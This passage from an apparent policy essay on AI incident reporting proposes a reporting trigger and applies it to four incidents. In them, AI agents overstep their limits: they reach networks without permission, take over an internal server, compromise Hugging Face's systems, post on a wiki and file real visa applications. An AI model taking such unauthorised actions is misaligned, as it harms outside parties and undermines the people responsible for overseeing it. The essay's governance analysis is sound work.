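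A regulator could investigate instead, with powers to compel answers, but staff might be less candid. Wei and Heim also warn that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad. Aviation uses both, with a separate investigator looking for causes while the regulator looks for violations. Doing the same for AI would cost more, and the two bodies would compete for the few people who understand frontier models.

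Under a narrower proposal from California, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every emergency order to shut down a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposal needs legislation. It wouldn't have led to an investigation of the Hugging Face breach, because the breach was over before OpenAI knew about it and there was nothing left to shut down.

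Outside evaluators working inside the laboratory could notice problems sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators on 12 September as the first of three steps to slow AI development. Anthropic committed only to that step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Unlike the experts in Hungary's proposal, these evaluators would be there by the company's agreement, and the pledges give them no legal power to stop a test.

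The presence of embedded evaluators could still change what a company finds, as the discovery of Anthropic's fourth incident suggests. But they would be a poor choice to lead an investigation, because an evaluator who had watched engineers set up a test and raised no objection would be investigating their own mistake. They would do better to preserve the evidence and hand it to someone else.

### A draft trigger, applied to four incidents

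A trigger based on behaviour could read as follows:

> A developer must report when it has good reason to believe that one of its AI agents has done either of the following without permission from the people responsible for its task: (a) entered, changed or left something on a computer system belonging to somebody else, or (b) reached a network or system that the developer meant to keep it away from. An action is not permitted merely because the agent's instructions don't mention it. The duty applies in training, testing, internal use and public use, whether or not the agent caused harm. Related actions count as one incident, even if several agents took part.

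Reports under (a) would be due within 72 hours. Events that fall only under (b) would go into a monthly list, due ten days after the month ends, with a line or two on each. An instruction to book a flight would count as permission for the ordinary steps, so filling in an airline's form wouldn't need to be reported. An agent that robbed a bank on a criminal's instructions would also have had permission, so the law would need a separate rule for misuse.

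| Incident | Part that applies | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | (b) in May, then (a) | First sighting of unauthorised internet use in the list due on 10 June; full report by 23 July |
| OpenAI: German-language wiki | (a) | 72 hours after OpenAI had good reason to suspect its agents, so by 7 September at the latest |
| OpenAI: training run of 20 September | (b) | In the list due on 10 October |
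| Anthropic: visa applications | (a) | 72 hours after Anthropic found them |

In the Hugging Face case, a regulator would have learned from the monthly list in early June that OpenAI's agents were getting online without permission, a month before the attack. But the agents' takeover of an internal server on 5 July would have appeared only in the list due on 10 August. A legislator could require a report within 72 hours when a second event of this kind occurs within two months. That report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face's live systems.

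In the wiki case, OpenAI could no longer argue that there was no security incident. It also wouldn't matter that anyone may edit the site, because the test is whether the people running the agents had allowed them to post there. The latest date assumes that OpenAI knew nothing before the researchers published on 4 September. If officials had known for weeks, as Reuters reported, the report was due in August or earlier.

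The training run is the mildest of the four cases, since the agent only asked a chatbot a question. A one-line entry in a monthly list seems about right for it.

A three-day reporting deadline is hardest to justify for the visa applications. The State Department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. But the model used the real form because a practice version failed to load. Something similar happened when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The model filed visa applications in May and again in August. If a monthly search had found the first batch, Anthropic could have repaired the practice form before the second.
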